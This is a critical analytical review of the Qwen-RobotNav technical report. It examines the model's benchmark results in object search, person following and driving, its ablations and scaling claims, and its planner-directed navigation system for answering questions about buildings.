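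## Simulation tests of object search, person following and driving

Besides testing how the model follows written routes, the Qwen team ran simulator tests in which it had to find an object without directions, keep up with a moving person or plan a car's path.

### Object search

The MP3D and HM3D benchmarks place a simulated robot in a scanned building and give it the name of an object from a fixed list, such as "chair". The run succeeds if the robot stops close to an object of that kind. MP3D uses the Matterport3D buildings, and HM3D uses another collection of scans, mainly of homes.

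On MP3D, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-RobotNav found the object in 52.2% of runs, compared with 46.6% for CogNav, the best earlier model in the Qwen team's comparison. The 5.6-point lead is a good result because Qwen-RobotNav used only colour images, while CogNav also used a depth sensor or odometry (a measurement of how far the robot has moved). The two models' SPL was almost the same, at 16.0% and 16.1%.

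On HM3D, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 75.6% of runs, compared with 73.7% for Uni-NaVid and 72.5% for CogNav, but the scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Qwen-RobotNav ran on version 2, from 2023, while the earlier models ran on version 1, from a 2022 competition. Version 2 has revised object labels and draws on 216 buildings instead of 120.

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* calls version 2 harder and presents the higher score as a win "despite this disadvantage". It is not clear that version 2 is harder. More buildings make the test more varied, but they don't make the average search longer. The new labels could make the test easier. For example, if the old labels missed a sofa, a robot that stopped beside it would fail under those labels but succeed under the corrected ones. Testing one model on both versions would show which is harder. The Qwen team also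 claims a new record on version 2, but its table contains no other model's result on that version. The 75.6% score shows that Qwen-RobotNav usually finds common objects, but not that it finds them more often than Uni-NaVid does.

The third benchmark, HM3D-OVON, uses the HM3D buildings but a much wider range of object names. Of its three test sets, "Seen" uses names from the benchmark's training data, "Synonyms" uses other words for the same objects, and "Unseen" uses kinds of object absent from that data. All figures are in per cent.

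| Model | Seen SR | Synonyms SR | Unseen SR | Seen SPL | Synonyms SPL | Unseen SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 41.3 | 43.9 | 39.5 | 21.1 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| NavFoM | 40.1 | 45.4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 32.6 | 31.9 |
| ABot-N0 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 57.7 | 60.1 | 53.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 56.1 | 57.8 | 51.2 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 24.0 |

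Qwen-RobotNav-4B has the highest success rate on two of the three sets and is less than a point behind ABot-N0 on the third. It used one forward camera, while ABot-N0 had a wider view. The Qwen team slightly overstates this disadvantage by saying that ABot-N0 has 360-degree coverage, since the panoramic set-up described in *ABot-N0* has no rear view.

Qwen-RobotNav may have trained on searches for many of the objects in the Unseen set, which makes its result there weaker evidence of how well it finds unfamiliar objects. When the Qwen team generated the training searches, a vision-language model could name any object in view, and the team describes no step that removed the names reserved for this test. NavFoM also did better on Unseen than on Seen, so the three sets aren't neatly ordered from easy to hard.

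Qwen-RobotNav's weak point is the length of its searches. On the Unseen set, dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average path efficiency in successful runs of 0.39 for the 4-billion-parameter version, 0.56 for ABot-N0 and 0.71 for NavFoM. A robot would score 0.39 if it travelled about 2.5 times the shortest distance in every successful run, 0.56 if it travelled 1.8 times that distance, and 0.71 if it travelled 1.4 times. NavFoM's score is probably a little inflated, because models that find fewer objects tend to find the nearby ones. ABot-N0 is a fairer comparison because it finds almost as many objects as Qwen-RobotNav.

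The Qwen team attributes the long searches to the model's exploratory training paths, which teach it to search room by room. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion version learned from the same paths and scores 0.47 per success. The single forward camera may also contribute, because the robot has to turn or enter a room to check it, whereas side cameras would let it look in as it passes the door. Entering the room lowers SPL, which counts only distance, but turning on the spot doesn't. Running Qwen-RobotNav on this benchmark with four cameras would show how much of the extra distance comes from its narrow view.

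### Person following

*TrackVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the EVT-Bench benchmark and a person-following model named after the paper. Jiazhao Zhang, one of Qwen-RobotNav's project leads, was a joint first author. In the benchmark, simulated people walk through scanned buildings at 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second, with pauses. The robot starts near the person it has to follow, roughly facing them. The run ends when the person finishes their route or the robot bumps into them.

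The benchmark has three measures:

- The tracking rate is the share of time steps in which the robot is following the person properly.
- The success rate depends on how the run ends. The robot must be facing the person from a distance of 1 to 3 metres.
- The collision rate is the share of runs that end because the robot hit the person it was following. Bumping into a wall or a chair doesn't count.

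The Qwen team used the easiest of three test sets, Single-Target Tracking, which has 1,405 runs. The last column below is 100% minus successes and collisions. It covers runs in which the robot didn't hit the person but ended too near, too far away or facing the wrong way.

| Model | Tracking rate | Success rate | Collision rate | Ended out of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackVLA | 78.6 | 85.1 | 1.65 | 13.3 |
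| TrackVLA++ | 81.0 | 86.0 | 2.10 | 11.9 |
| NavFoM | 80.5 | 85.0 | not given | – |
| ABot-N0 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 8.54 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 90.0 | 77.4 | 6.40 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 89.7 | 78.6 | 5.70 | 15.7 |

Qwen-RobotNav-4B has the highest tracking rate in the comparison, but both versions have a lower success rate than all four of these rivals. A run can have a tracking rate of 95% and still fail, for example if the robot follows properly for the first 95 of 100 steps and then falls behind.

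The 4-billion version also hits people more often than TrackVLA does, in about 90 of the 1,405 runs compared with TrackVLA's 23. The extra collisions account for nearly 5 of the 7.7 points by which its success rate trails TrackVLA's. Collisions don't explain why it also trails ABot-N0, which hits people even more often but rarely ends a run out of position.

The Qwen team suggests that training on many tasks made its model follow people more closely but also made it "more conservative in declaring episode success". The team did not test this idea, and it doesn't fit the benchmark as Wang and colleagues define it, because the robot never declares success. The simulator ends the run and checks where the robot is. The team also describes ABot-N0 and TrackVLA++ as specifically optimised for tracking. *TrackVLA++* (2025) does describe a specialised tracker, but one built on NavFoM, a general model.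 ABot-N0 is also a general model, trained for five tasks, and NavFoM covers a similar range. Both have much higher success rates than Qwen-RobotNav, so training on many tasks evidently doesn't have to lower the success rate.

The small network that outputs Qwen-RobotNav's waypoints is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues compared several designs for this network in TrackVLA on a harder test set. A plain three-layer network succeeded in 45.8% of runs and hit the person in 10.1%. A diffusion model, which refines rough candidate paths, succeeded in 57.6% and hit the person in 5.8%. Making the plain network as large as the diffusion model closed only part of the gap. Qwen-RobotNav also uses a plain network, so it may have the same weakness. But this is unlikely to be the main reason, because NavFoM also learns by minimising squared error and reaches 85.0%.

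A simpler possibility is that Qwen-RobotNav brakes too late when the person stops. It has no separate "stop" output, so to stop it has to shorten its predicted path in time. A robot that follows closely and brakes late would have a high tracking rate, hit people fairly often and end some runs less than 1 metre away, which matches the results. If this is right, most of the out-of-position runs should end too close to the person. The Qwen team could check this from the final distances, which it does not report.

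*TRACE* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly evaluated unchanged models on EVT-Bench and got success rates up to 2.7 points apart and collision rates up to 1.4 points apart. It also found that the published evaluation software carries information over from one run to the next, which mainly affects the two harder test sets. The differences between the two sizes of Qwen-RobotNav are therefore too small to interpret, as are the differences among the four rivals' success rates. The gap of more than 6 points between those rivals and Qwen-RobotNav is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

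The gap may be fixable with reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues built a tracker on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It initially succeeded on 78.3% of single-target runs, about the same as Qwen-RobotNav. They then applied a short round of reinforcement learning to the part that outputs waypoints, using 200 practice runs. The success rate rose to 86.5%, while the collision rate stayed at about 4%. Qwen-RobotNav might gain less, because the smaller tracker mostly failed by losing the person early, and Qwen-RobotNav can't be doing that very often with a tracking rate of 90%.

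Single-target runs also don't test whether a robot can pick the right person out of a group. Only one person is present, and the commands are as simple as "Follow the man". In the Distracted set, other people cross the target's path, and the command describes the target's appearance. In the Ambiguity set, some of the other people look identical to the target, and the robot has to keep following the first person it saw. TrackVLA's success rate falls from 85.1% on single targets to 57.6% on the Distracted set and 50.2% on the Ambiguity set. Later work such as *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (2026) uses all three sets. Nearly all of Qwen-RobotNav's training data for this task came from single-target runs, so its 90.0% single-target result is weak evidence that it could follow one person through a crowd.

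Wang and colleagues also tested how much memory person following needs. On the Distracted set, TrackVLA succeeded in 29.9% of runs with no past images, 57.6% with the latest 32 and 56.5% with the latest 64. This supports the Qwen team's view that the task depends on recent images and gains little from older ones.

### Driving on NAVSIM

NAVSIM tests short driving plans on recordings of real driving. Dauner and colleagues (2024) built it from OpenScene, the dataset that supplied nearly all of Qwen-RobotNav's driving data. At each test moment, the model receives camera images and outputs a fixed path for the next 4 seconds. Software then moves a simulated car along that path on a top-down map, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model gets no new images during those 4 seconds.

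Much of everyday driving would make this test too easy, so Dauner and colleagues removed moments in which a car could score above 80% just by keeping its speed and direction. On the roughly 12,000 moments that remain, a car that does this scores 20.6%, while the human driver's actual path scores 94.8%.

The result is the PDM score, or PDMS, named after a rule-based driving program called the Predictive Driver Model. For each test moment it is

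PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

All five parts lie between 0 and 1:

- NC, "no at-fault collisions", is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- EP, ego progress, compares the car's progress along the route with what the rule-based program could safely achieve.
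- TTC, time to collision, drops to 0 if at any moment the car would soon hit another vehicle by keeping its speed and direction.
- C, comfort, depends on whether the car accelerates and brakes smoothly.

Suppose a car stays on the road, hits nothing, drives smoothly at a safe distance and makes 80% of the possible progress. It scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.92. If it gets too close to the car in front, the score drops to 0.5. If it leaves the road, the score is 0, however well it did otherwise.

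Qwen-RobotNav's NC score of 99.8% means that its plans almost never caused a collision. The technical report's table wrongly expands NC as "Navigation Compliance", which makes the score look like evidence that the model nearly always followed its route instruction. The PDM score doesn't check whether the car obeys traffic lights or stop signs.

Qwen-RobotNav-4B scored 91.4% and the 8-billion-parameter version 90.9% when the Qwen team put the true trajectory from the previous three frames into the prompt. Without it, both versions scored 79.5%, and every part of the score except comfort was lower. For the 4-billion version, the score for drivable area compliance (DAC) fell from 97.5% to 90.9% and the score for time to collision (TTC) from 98.5% to 89.0%.

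Three NAVSIM frames cover 1.5 seconds. The car's path over that time shows its speed and whether it is already turning. Both matter for a 4-second plan, in which a car covers 20 metres at 5 metres per second and 40 metres at 10. Using this information is fair because a real car can record its own movements. It would be a problem only if the "ground-truth trajectories" in the prompt continued past the present moment, since they would then contain part of the answer. The team describes them as history, so they probably don't, but a published example prompt would show for certain.

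Other models on NAVSIM also receive information about the car's motion, though not all receive the same kind:

| Model | Information about the car's own motion | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Ego Status MLP, a small network without cameras | Current speed and acceleration | 65.6 |
| UniAD | Current speed and acceleration | 83.4 |
| TransFuser | Current speed and acceleration | 84.0 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | No past trajectory | 79.5 |
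| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | True trajectory from the previous three frames | 91.4 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | Past trajectory and current state | 90.7 |

Using the score of 79.5 to compare Qwen-RobotNav with its rivals is unfair to it if that version had no measure of its speed, since the rivals did. The technical report doesn't specify whether that version received the current speed. Using the score of 91.4 may favor Qwen-RobotNav, because UniAD and TransFuser had only current readings. The fairest comparison with those two would give Qwen-RobotNav only its current speed and acceleration, but the Qwen team reports no such test. The report also doesn't list the inputs of the model's closest rivals, ReflectDrive (91.1) and ReCogDrive (90.8).

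Qwen-RobotNav seems to depend on motion data much more than TransFuser does. When Dauner and colleagues withheld speed and acceleration from TransFuser, its score fell by 1.5 to 2.6 points, compared with about 12 for Qwen-RobotNav-4B. TransFuser also uses a laser scanner and is designed specifically for driving, so it may be better at planning from the scene itself.

Qwen-RobotNav compares better with the Qwen team's own later driving model. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a model with extra components for 3D object detection and path planning, trained with reinforcement learning on driving scores. Given the past trajectory and the car's current state, that model scored 90.7, slightly less than Qwen-RobotNav-4B. This is an impressive result on short driving plans for a general navigation model given the same kind of information.

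The score of 91.4 was not a record, although the Qwen team's abstract lists it as one. *Driving on Registers* (2026), published five months earlier, reports scores of 94.0 and 94.6 for DrivoR, a driving model that uses only cameras. Hydra-MDP, the winner of the first NAVSIM competition, had already scored 91.3 in 2024. The 0.3-point lead over ReflectDrive is too small to rely on, because when Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser three times with the same settings, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points.

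### Driving on AlpaSim

The technical report calls its NAVSIM results "closed-loop", which usually means that a model sees the consequences of its actions and plans again. As *S2Planner* (2026) points out, NAVSIM isn't closed-loop in this sense, because the model plans only once. Nvidia's driving simulator, AlpaSim, does let a model plan again after it acts.

AlpaSim's scenes are three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded drives. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the model predicts a movement, the simulator moves the car, and the model plans again from the new view. A scene lasts about 20 seconds in one of the two tracks of AlpaSim's 2026 challenge, according to *Argus* (2026). Other road users in that track repeat their recorded movements, so they don't brake or make room for the car.

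The Qwen team ran its model on 920 scenarios without any training on AlpaSim or its scenes, so the test is zero-shot. It compared the results with those of Alpamayo-R1, a model designed for this setting:

| Model | Close encounters (%) | Off-road (%) | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1-0.5B | 9 | 19 | 0.35 |
| Alpamayo-R1-10B | 4 | 16 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 22 | 34 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 22 | 27 | 0.17 |

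A close encounter counts only when the tested car is responsible, which excludes those from behind. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) defines an off-road event as the car touching the road's edge while not fully inside the lane area. The technical report doesn't define the AlpaSim score. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* uses a score from 0 to 1 that depends on progress along the route and drops to 0 after an at-fault collision or an off-road event. This may not be the same score.

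The 8-billion-parameter version left the road in about 250 of the 920 scenarios and had a close encounter in about 200. Some scenarios may include both failures, so between 27% and 49% had at least one. For Alpamayo-R1-10B, the range is 16% to 20%. These rates are far too high for driving on public roads, especially since the failures occur within seconds.

These results look very different from NAVSIM's, where 97.5% of the 4-billion version's plans stayed on the road. Part of the reason is that small errors build up when each plan starts from where the last one left the car. For example, if a car travels at 10 metres per second, plans twice a second, and turns 0.1 degrees too far to the left with each plan, the uncorrected error puts it about 30 centimetres off course after 4 seconds, which is harmless in most lanes. After 20 seconds, five times as long, the car is about 7 metres off course,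 which is more than 20 times as far and roughly two lanes away.

Each time the model plans again, it has a chance to notice the drift and steer back, as a good driver would. But its driving data comes from recordings of people driving normally, who rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so it has few examples of steering back. The same weakness of imitation learning affects a robot in the wrong room.

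Using the past trajectory as an input could add to the problem. On NAVSIM, the trajectory always comes from a competent human driver, so continuing it smoothly is often a good plan. In AlpaSim, it results from the model's own driving, so continuing it smoothly would also continue any drift. The technical report doesn't specify whether the AlpaSim runs included this input, so its effect there is unknown.

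Dauner and colleagues found some direct evidence that short tests miss such problems. They compared many driving programs' PDM scores with the programs' results in a simulator that let them replan during a drive. The two agreed more closely for 4-second drives than for 15-second ones. The researchers also warn that a high PDM score doesn't guarantee good driving over a longer period. NAVSIM's second version partly addresses this weakness with scenes in which the car starts shifted or rotated from its recorded position, but the Qwen team reports results only for the first version.

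Accumulating errors may not explain the whole gap to Alpamayo-R1, because the AlpaSim scenes come from a different collection of recordings, with cameras and roads that are new to Qwen-RobotNav. Scoring its single 4-second plans on these scenes would help separate the two causes. If those plans were good, accumulating errors would explain most of the gap, but if they were poor, the unfamiliar cameras and roads would be the more likely cause. Training on similar recordings might then be enough to improve the results.

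## Experiments on data, model size and visual settings

The Qwen team varied the amount of navigation data, the token budget B and the temporal decay γ one at a time, keeping everything else the same, to see how each affected the model's performance. It also ran two sizes of the model on its simulator benchmarks.

### More navigation data

The team trained the model on between 12.5% and 100% of its navigation data. More data clearly helped on most tasks, especially driving and the long written routes of RxR. Person following improved quickly with a moderate amount of data and then levelled off, with small fluctuations.

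The model's success rate in person following is well below that of its closest rivals. Given the early levelling-off, more samples of the same kind probably won't close that gap, though adding different examples, such as people who stop suddenly, might do so.

The RxR result is harder to interpret because the team doesn't say how it selected the smaller datasets. If it picked samples at random, an eighth of the instruction-following data would be about 700,000 samples, or about 23 per recorded clip. The smallest dataset would include nearly every route and building, and the gains would come mostly from more pictures and rewordings of the same routes. If the team removed whole buildings, the gains would show that training on more varied places helps.

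*LightNav-0* separately tests the effects of more training data and more training environments, on a model that also starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Increasing the data from an eighth of the set to all of it raised success on RxR by 12.3 points, and increasing the number of environments by the same factor raised it by 21.1. On R2R the gains were 13.2 and 16.7 points. The last doubling of the data added only 0.8 points on R2R and 1.4 on RxR. Qwen-RobotNav's R2R and RxR training routes come from only about 60 buildings, so routes in new buildings would probably help it more than further versions of the existing routes.

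Kong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers in Navigation?*, also found that performance levels off at different amounts of training data for different tasks. Their model, NaviBridge, guides ground robots, drones and cars. When they increased its training data from a quarter to the full amount, success rose from 87.1% to 93.3% in outdoor navigation and from 41.6% to 55.4% in drone flights with written instructions. Indoors, increasing the data from a quarter to half raised success from 88.8% to 94.2%, but using the full dataset raised it only to 95.4%.

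They made further progress indoors by adding samples that show how to recover from the model's own mistakes. A version trained only on ground navigation failed 8 of 240 indoor tasks, but it completed all 240 after they added 83,600 of these samples. The tasks gave the robot coordinates instead of a written route, so the result may not carry over fully to RxR. But Qwen-RobotNav's training included no such corrections, and adding them may be a more efficient way to improve it than adding millions more ordinary samples.

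### Token budget and temporal decay

The team tested the visual settings with the 4-billion-parameter model on 500 R2R runs. With γ fixed at 2, increasing the token budget from 2,048 to 4,608 raised the success rate from 70.8% to 74.6%. Oracle success, which also counts runs that pass the goal without stopping there, rose from 78.9% to a peak of 82.7% at 3,584 tokens and then fell slightly.

The next experiment kept the budget at 3,072 and raised γ from 0.5 to 3.5, which favours recent pictures more strongly. Oracle success rose from 78.8% to 82.6%. The ordinary success rate peaked at 72.5% when γ was 3.0, then fell slightly.

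These differences are small for 500 runs. At a success rate of 72%, the standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 500) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 percentage points. If the team had used different runs for each setting, the difference between two settings would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, and a gain of 3.8 points could well be chance.

But the team reused the same 500 runs, so each setting faced the same easy and hard routes. How reliable the gain is then depends on how many runs changed from failure to success and how many changed the other way. A gain of 3.8 points is a net gain of 19 runs. If 34 runs improved and 15 got worse, the standard error would be only 1.4 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If 109 improved and 90 got worse, the standard error would be 2.8 points again. The team doesn't report these counts, so a larger budget probably helps, though this isn't certain.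 The slight declines after the peaks are too small to interpret, although the team takes them as signs of diminishing returns and of a trade-off between recent and old pictures.

The figures of 72.5% and 82.7% can't come from exactly 500 single runs, because each run is worth 0.2 points. The team may have averaged repeated runs or left a few out. The 500 runs may also be slightly easier than the full set, on which the same model succeeds 69.5% of the time with panoramic cameras. The 74.6% is therefore not comparable with other models' scores on all of R2R.

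The trials support the team's claim that the model can handle settings moderately outside its training ranges. Both trials included settings beyond those ranges, and the success rate was highest at 4,608 tokens, above the training maximum of 4,096.

The trials provide less support for the idea that γ needs careful tuning. Raising γ from 0.5 to 3.5 increases the newest moment's weight from 1.6 to 33 times that of the oldest, but this changed oracle success by less than 4 points. The choice of γ therefore has little effect, at least on R2R.

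The effect might be larger at smaller token budgets. In NavFoM's tests, the rule for choosing old pictures mattered more at 1,024 tokens than at 2,048, and the Qwen team didn't report results below 2,048. A robot with a weak onboard computer might need a budget that small.

### Is the larger model better?

*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* claims "favourable scaling from 2B to 8B parameters", but neither its benchmark tables nor its text gives a score for a 2B model. The claim is therefore based on comparing the 4B and 8B models. The table shows how many percentage points the 8B model gains or loses relative to the 4B model.

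| Test | Change in success rate | Change in SPL |
|---|---|---|
| R2R, one camera | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| R2R, panoramic | +2.6 | +3.0 |
| RxR, one camera | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| RxR, panoramic | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| VLNVerse, detailed commands | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| VLNVerse, coarse commands | +5.3 | +4.2 |
| VLN-PE | +5.2 | +6.0 |
| Object search, MP3D | −3.4 | +1.7 |
| Object search, HM3D | −4.4 | +2.4 |
| Object search, HM3D-OVON Seen | −1.6 | +4.1 |
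| Object search, HM3D-OVON Synonyms | −2.3 | +3.7 |
| Object search, HM3D-OVON Unseen | −1.9 | +3.1 |
| Person following | +1.2 | – |

The larger model is better at following written directions, except on R2R with one camera. Several of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, including the 1.2 points on single-camera R2R and the 1.3 points on panoramic RxR. The gain on VLN-PE is more convincing because it is nearly three standard errors. The team appears to have trained each size only once, so some of the differences may come from random variation between training runs.

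On all five object-search tests, the smaller model finds the object more often, but the larger one has the higher SPL. The larger model may end its searches sooner, which would save distance on easy searches but also make it stop at the wrong object more often. If it were simply better at guessing where objects are, it should also find them more often. The team doesn't report the lengths of the failed searches, which would help to check whether the larger model stops sooner.

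Driving results are mixed too. The smaller model scores 0.5 points higher on NAVSIM, which is too little to matter. On AlpaSim, the larger model leaves the road in 27% of scenarios, compared with 34% for the smaller one, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

The results in *LightNav-0* suggest how a 2-billion-parameter Qwen-RobotNav might have performed. Replacing the 2-billion version of Qwen3-VL with the 4-billion version raised LightNav-0's success rate from 59.9% to 68.5% on R2R and from 64.0% to 73.6% on RxR. With the 8-billion version, the success rate was 1.6 points lower than with the 4-billion version on R2R and 0.5 points lower on RxR. Qwen-RobotNav therefore probably improves a good deal between 2 and 4 billion parameters, but beyond that, a larger model seems to help only on some tasks. For object search, the 4-billion version looks like the better choice unless short routes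 matter more than finding the object.

### Design claims without a test

The team did not compare task-specific visual settings with one fixed setting across several tasks, although the main idea of Qwen-RobotNav depends on the result. The team also does not list the settings behind its benchmark scores, so it is unclear whether it adjusted them for each task.

This comparison would need no new training. The team could run the finished model on RxR, object search and person following with the same range of settings, choose the best setting for each task on one set of runs, and compare those settings with the best shared setting on another set. If the shared setting did almost as well, the adjustable interface would be convenient but would not explain the model's high scores. This outcome is quite plausible because route following, which supposedly depends most on old pictures, did well in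 the R2R trials with a strong preference for recent ones. The same preference should suit person following.

The test should also compare using the latest moments with using a random selection from the whole run. That choice may matter more than γ because it determines which images the model receives.

To test whether joint training builds skills that all five tasks share, researchers would need to train a separate model on each task. Person following is the best task to start with, because the team suggests that training on many tasks may have lowered its success rate. It accounts for about a tenth of the samples, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on it alone might take around 270 hours on H100 chips, if training time grows in proportion to the data.

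Other groups have found that joint training usually helps, though not equally on every task. *OneVLA* (2026) reports that training on navigation and robot-arm tasks together raised success on R2R by 7.3 points, to 56.1%, with the same number of training steps. When Kong and colleagues trained one model on all their tasks, it succeeded in 55.5% of drone flights, compared with 42.0% for a model trained only on flights. Their driving score rose from 35.2 to 40.7. But the model did slightly worse in ground navigation than one trained only on indoor and outdoor ground data.

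The joint drone model completed 242 more flights overall, and about four-fifths of this gain came from flights that no longer left the goal area after reaching it. The model probably learned this from the ground data, which contained many examples of slowing down and stopping at a target. In driving, the share of plans that met all four safety and traffic-rule conditions rose by 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.0), but the cars made less progress along the road. The same tendency to stop may have made them too cautious.

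Something similar may have happened to Qwen-RobotNav, whose training data also includes many examples of slowing down near a target. On NAVSIM it almost never causes a collision, but it makes less progress than its two closest rivals (84.4% against 86.9% and 87.3%). Testing a version trained only on driving would show whether the other tasks are the cause.

The claim that vision-language data prevents the model from collapsing into simple reactions also lacks a direct test. The nearest new evidence comes from *LightNav-0*, which trained Qwen3-VL on questions about space and objects before teaching it to navigate. This extra preparation raised the average success rate over eight benchmark settings from 60.5% to 63.0%, with gains in all eight. However, both versions saw vision-language data during navigation training, so the result doesn't show what happens without it. Training on paths alone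 could also affect the adjustable interface. Qwen-RobotNav relies on ordinary words to identify its cameras and to receive instructions from a planner, and both could stop working properly if such training damaged its understanding of language.

The written camera and time labels need to be tested separately against other kinds of label. Zhang and colleagues showed with NavFoM that the choice of label can greatly affect performance. The model had a success rate of 64.4% on RxR with its special tokens, in which a trained component processes the time and camera angle. The rate was 59.1% with a separately learned token for each viewpoint, and 53.6% with tokens that carried the time and angle without the trained processing.

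The team didn't compare training at randomly varied settings with training at one fixed setting. Random variation may reduce accuracy somewhat, because the model has to learn to handle many settings instead of specialising in one. If a model trained at a fixed setting did better on every task, users would have to choose between accuracy and flexibility.

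## Navigation directed by a planning model

A request such as "find my mug" doesn't specify a route, and the mug could be in any of several rooms. For tasks like this, the Qwen team uses Qwen3.6-Plus, a large general-purpose model, as the planner. The planner splits the request into steps and calls Qwen-RobotNav to carry out each one. Qwen-RobotNav chooses the path, so the planner doesn't have to work out every turn.

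### A search for a mug

Each call contains a sub-goal in plain language, a task mode (route, point, object or tracking) and the visual settings. The planner mainly adjusts the token budget, the temporal decay, and whether the software keeps the latest moments or a random selection. The camera weights and the limits per picture usually stay at the robot's defaults.

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* uses a search for a mug as an example. The planner sends the sub-goal "Search the kitchen area for a mug" in object mode. For a search, the Qwen team recommends a large token budget, a weak preference for recent pictures, and moments from the whole run, so that Qwen-RobotNav can avoid places it has already checked. The robot enters the kitchen and checks the countertop and the dining table but finds no mug. The planner receives a short record of this and identifies a shelf in the corridor as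 still worth checking.

If the robot goes to the shelf and a mug comes into view, the planner can switch to point or tracking mode, with a smaller budget, a higher temporal decay and only the latest moments.

It is unclear how well this switch would work. Point mode needs the mug's coordinates, which would have to be estimated from colour pictures. Tracking mode was trained on examples of following people, and the team reports no tests of it on objects. The planner can also call separate vision tools to detect objects or describe a scene, which should help it check that the object on the shelf is a mug.

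*ABot-N0* had already described a planner used in this way. It splits a request into point goals and object searches, using point goals to cover long distances and searching for the object only once the robot is close, because object search is much less reliable over long distances. If its map already shows where the kitchen is, for example, it sends the robot straight there. Qwen-RobotNav adds to this by letting the planner choose how much of the visual history the navigator receives.

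The published tests probably did not use this addition. Two months later, *Scaffolding Foundation Models into Physical-World Agents Pushes the Frontier of Long-Horizon Navigation* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, described the system in more detail. It reports main scores identical to those in the technical report, so the results almost certainly come from the same system. The planner in that paper could choose only between route mode and object mode, and its calls had no field for the token budget or the temporal decay. If the June tests used the same calls, they provide no evidence that changing the visual settings during a task helps.

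### Records and the notebook

The planner does not receive the video from each run because the video would take up too much of its context window, the amount of text and images it can process at once. In the set-up that Lei and colleagues describe, one call can last 64 steps, and the robot has four cameras. At 256 tokens per picture, the video from four such calls would fill the window.

Software between the two models reduces each run to a short record. It keeps front-view images from every fourth step, up to 16 per call, and a vision-language model describes them. The record for the mug search lists the sub-goal, the mode and settings, the places checked, the objects seen and the outcome. It also lists the numbers of two key frames, which are stored images that the planner can retrieve if the text is not enough.

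Reporting only success or failure would save even more space, but the planner would lose anything the robot saw on the way. For example, the robot may have passed the shelf where the mug is during a failed search of the kitchen.

Even short records accumulate over a long task, so the software eventually removes older ones from the planner's context. Conclusions that the planner may need later therefore go into a notebook, which it receives at every turn. In the mug example, the entry records that the robot has searched the kitchen without finding a mug and that the corridor shelf in key frame 12 is still a possible location. In the version that Lei and colleagues tested, the notebook holds up to 100 entries and drops the oldest first.

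Entries about what the robot did not find also keep it from searching the kitchen twice and help the planner decide when it can answer "no", which its instructions allow only when the robot has covered the relevant area. But if the model that describes the pictures overlooks a mug on the kitchen table, the notebook will wrongly indicate that the mug isn't in the kitchen. The planner could find the mistake by looking at the key frames again, but only if one of them shows the mug and the planner has some reason to check.

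The technical report calls the notebook a "persistent cross-episode memory", which suggests that the robot remembers what it learned in earlier tasks. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, the notebook was empty at the start of every question. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026), a study of robots that answer several questions in the same building, describes this as common practice. It also found that leaving the memory on between questions is not enough. A household robot would also need to notice that somebody has moved a mug since yesterday, but the planner's instructions in the tests by Lei and colleagues state that nothing in the scene changes.

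### Answering questions about a building

The Qwen team tested the full system on embodied question answering, in which it explores a simulated building until it can answer a question such as whether the dishwasher is open. It has to decide where to look, get a good enough view and recognise when it has seen enough.

The team used three benchmarks, all set in buildings from the HM3D collection of scans. Qwen-RobotNav also trained on paths through HM3D buildings, and the team does not state whether it excluded the buildings used in these tests. One benchmark uses 500 of the collection's 1,000 buildings, so some overlap is quite likely. The navigator may therefore have had an advantage over systems that had never trained in these buildings.

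*Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) introduced HM-EQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions set in 267 buildings. The questions ask what an object is, how many there are, whether it is present, what state it is in or where it is. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, wrote them from pictures of the buildings, and the researchers removed those that were too easy or mentioned objects that weren't there.

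Each question has four options, but in yes-or-no questions two are fillers marked as not to be chosen. Questions about presence and state make up about 42% of the total. If they all have two real options and the rest have four, random guessing would score about 35%, which would make a score of 70% less impressive than it may seem.

MT-HM3D is harder because its questions involve several objects or rooms, such as whether the curtains in two rooms are the same colour. *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* (2025) introduced it with 1,587 questions in 500 buildings. The Qwen team labels it "MT-EQA" in its results table, but *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (2019) had already used that name for a different benchmark, built from synthetic houses.

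EXPRESS-Bench has 2,044 open-ended questions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) created it in *Beyond the Destination*, partly because they found many questions in older benchmarks ambiguous. For instance, a question about "the bedroom" may have more than one correct answer in a building with three bedrooms. They report that 35.6% of the questions in HM-EQA are ambiguous, compared with 9.7% in EXPRESS-Bench.

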